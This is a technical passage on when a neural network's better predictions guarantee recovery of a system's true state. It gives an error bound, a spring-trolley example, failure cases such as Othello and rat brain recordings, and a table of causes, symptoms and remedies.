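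Let $L$ be the largest error, over all possible states, that remains when the best possible method predicts the chosen answers from the learned state. Let $R$ be the largest error that remains when the best possible method reconstructs the full set of answers from the same learned state. Let $\omega(r)$ be the greatest difference between two states whose predicted answers differ by no more than $r$. Then

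$$L \le R \le \omega(2L)$$

If the network gives two states the same learned state, any method that works from it must make the same predictions for both. The best method's predictions are within $L$ of the true answers for each state, so the true answers differ by at most $2L$ and the states by at most $\omega(2L)$, which is the upper limit. The upper limit also holds if $L$ is replaced by the error of the network's own predictions, but the lower limit doesn't, because a network can predict badly even when its learned state contains all the information about the true state.

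For the trolley, suppose the questions are the push at every position from −2 to 2, and both stiffnesses lie between 0 and 10. If the network predicts the push only at x = 1.5, two trolleys with the same right-hand spring can have left-hand stiffnesses that differ by as much as 10, so even perfect predictions don't guarantee recovery. If it predicts the push at both 1.5 and −1.5, the answers are half the stiffnesses, so $\omega(r) = 2r$ and a prediction error of 0.1 limits the recovery error to 0.4.

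Better prediction guarantees better recovery in general only if the predicted answers eventually distinguish every pair of states. The set of states must also be compact, which roughly means that a finite number of examples can represent all of it at any chosen precision. Finally, the prediction error must be small for every possible state, including unrecorded ones. This requires every possible state to be close to a recorded one, and a network whose predictions don't change abruptly between recorded states.

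The failures are what we would expect if these conditions weren't met. Different Othello boards can have the same legal moves, and observing 5% of the neurons without perturbations may not be enough to distinguish a chain from a line attractor. Meeting the conditions can require many predicted answers. In the general bound for states with $d$ dimensions, halving the part of the error due to having too few takes $4^d$ times as many, or 64 times as many for three dimensions.

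The theorem does not guarantee that a linear translator will work, because the best reconstruction of the true state may be an arbitrarily complicated function of the learned state. The learned state consists of activations, and the theorem does not cover parameters. In the test on recordings from rats' brains, the true state was unknown, so the target was the hidden state of another network. Training raised the R² of the reconstruction by only 0.024 over an untrained network.

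### Causes, symptoms and remedies

The last row of the table covers separately trained networks, such as the recurrent ones whose raw weights showed no main direction of variance.

| Cause | Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unobserved parts | The model fits the recorded parts well, but its mechanism changes when recordings of more parts are added, or it predicts the effect of a perturbation badly | Perturb the system directly, supply known wiring, and record the parts that best separate the remaining explanations |
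| Narrow data | Networks agree under training conditions and disagree outside them, or different samples lead to different laws | Add conditions and prediction targets for which the candidate mechanisms give different answers |
| Excess capacity | Networks with the same outputs differ in weights and activations, or a long input history lets the network fit a curve instead of computing a force | Use fewer units or a shorter history, penalise large weights, and build in any known form of the equation |
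| No sharing between systems | A translator works for networks from one random start and fails for those from another | Train one network with system-specific parameters, start all networks from the same trained one, or use a translator that reads responses to probe inputs |
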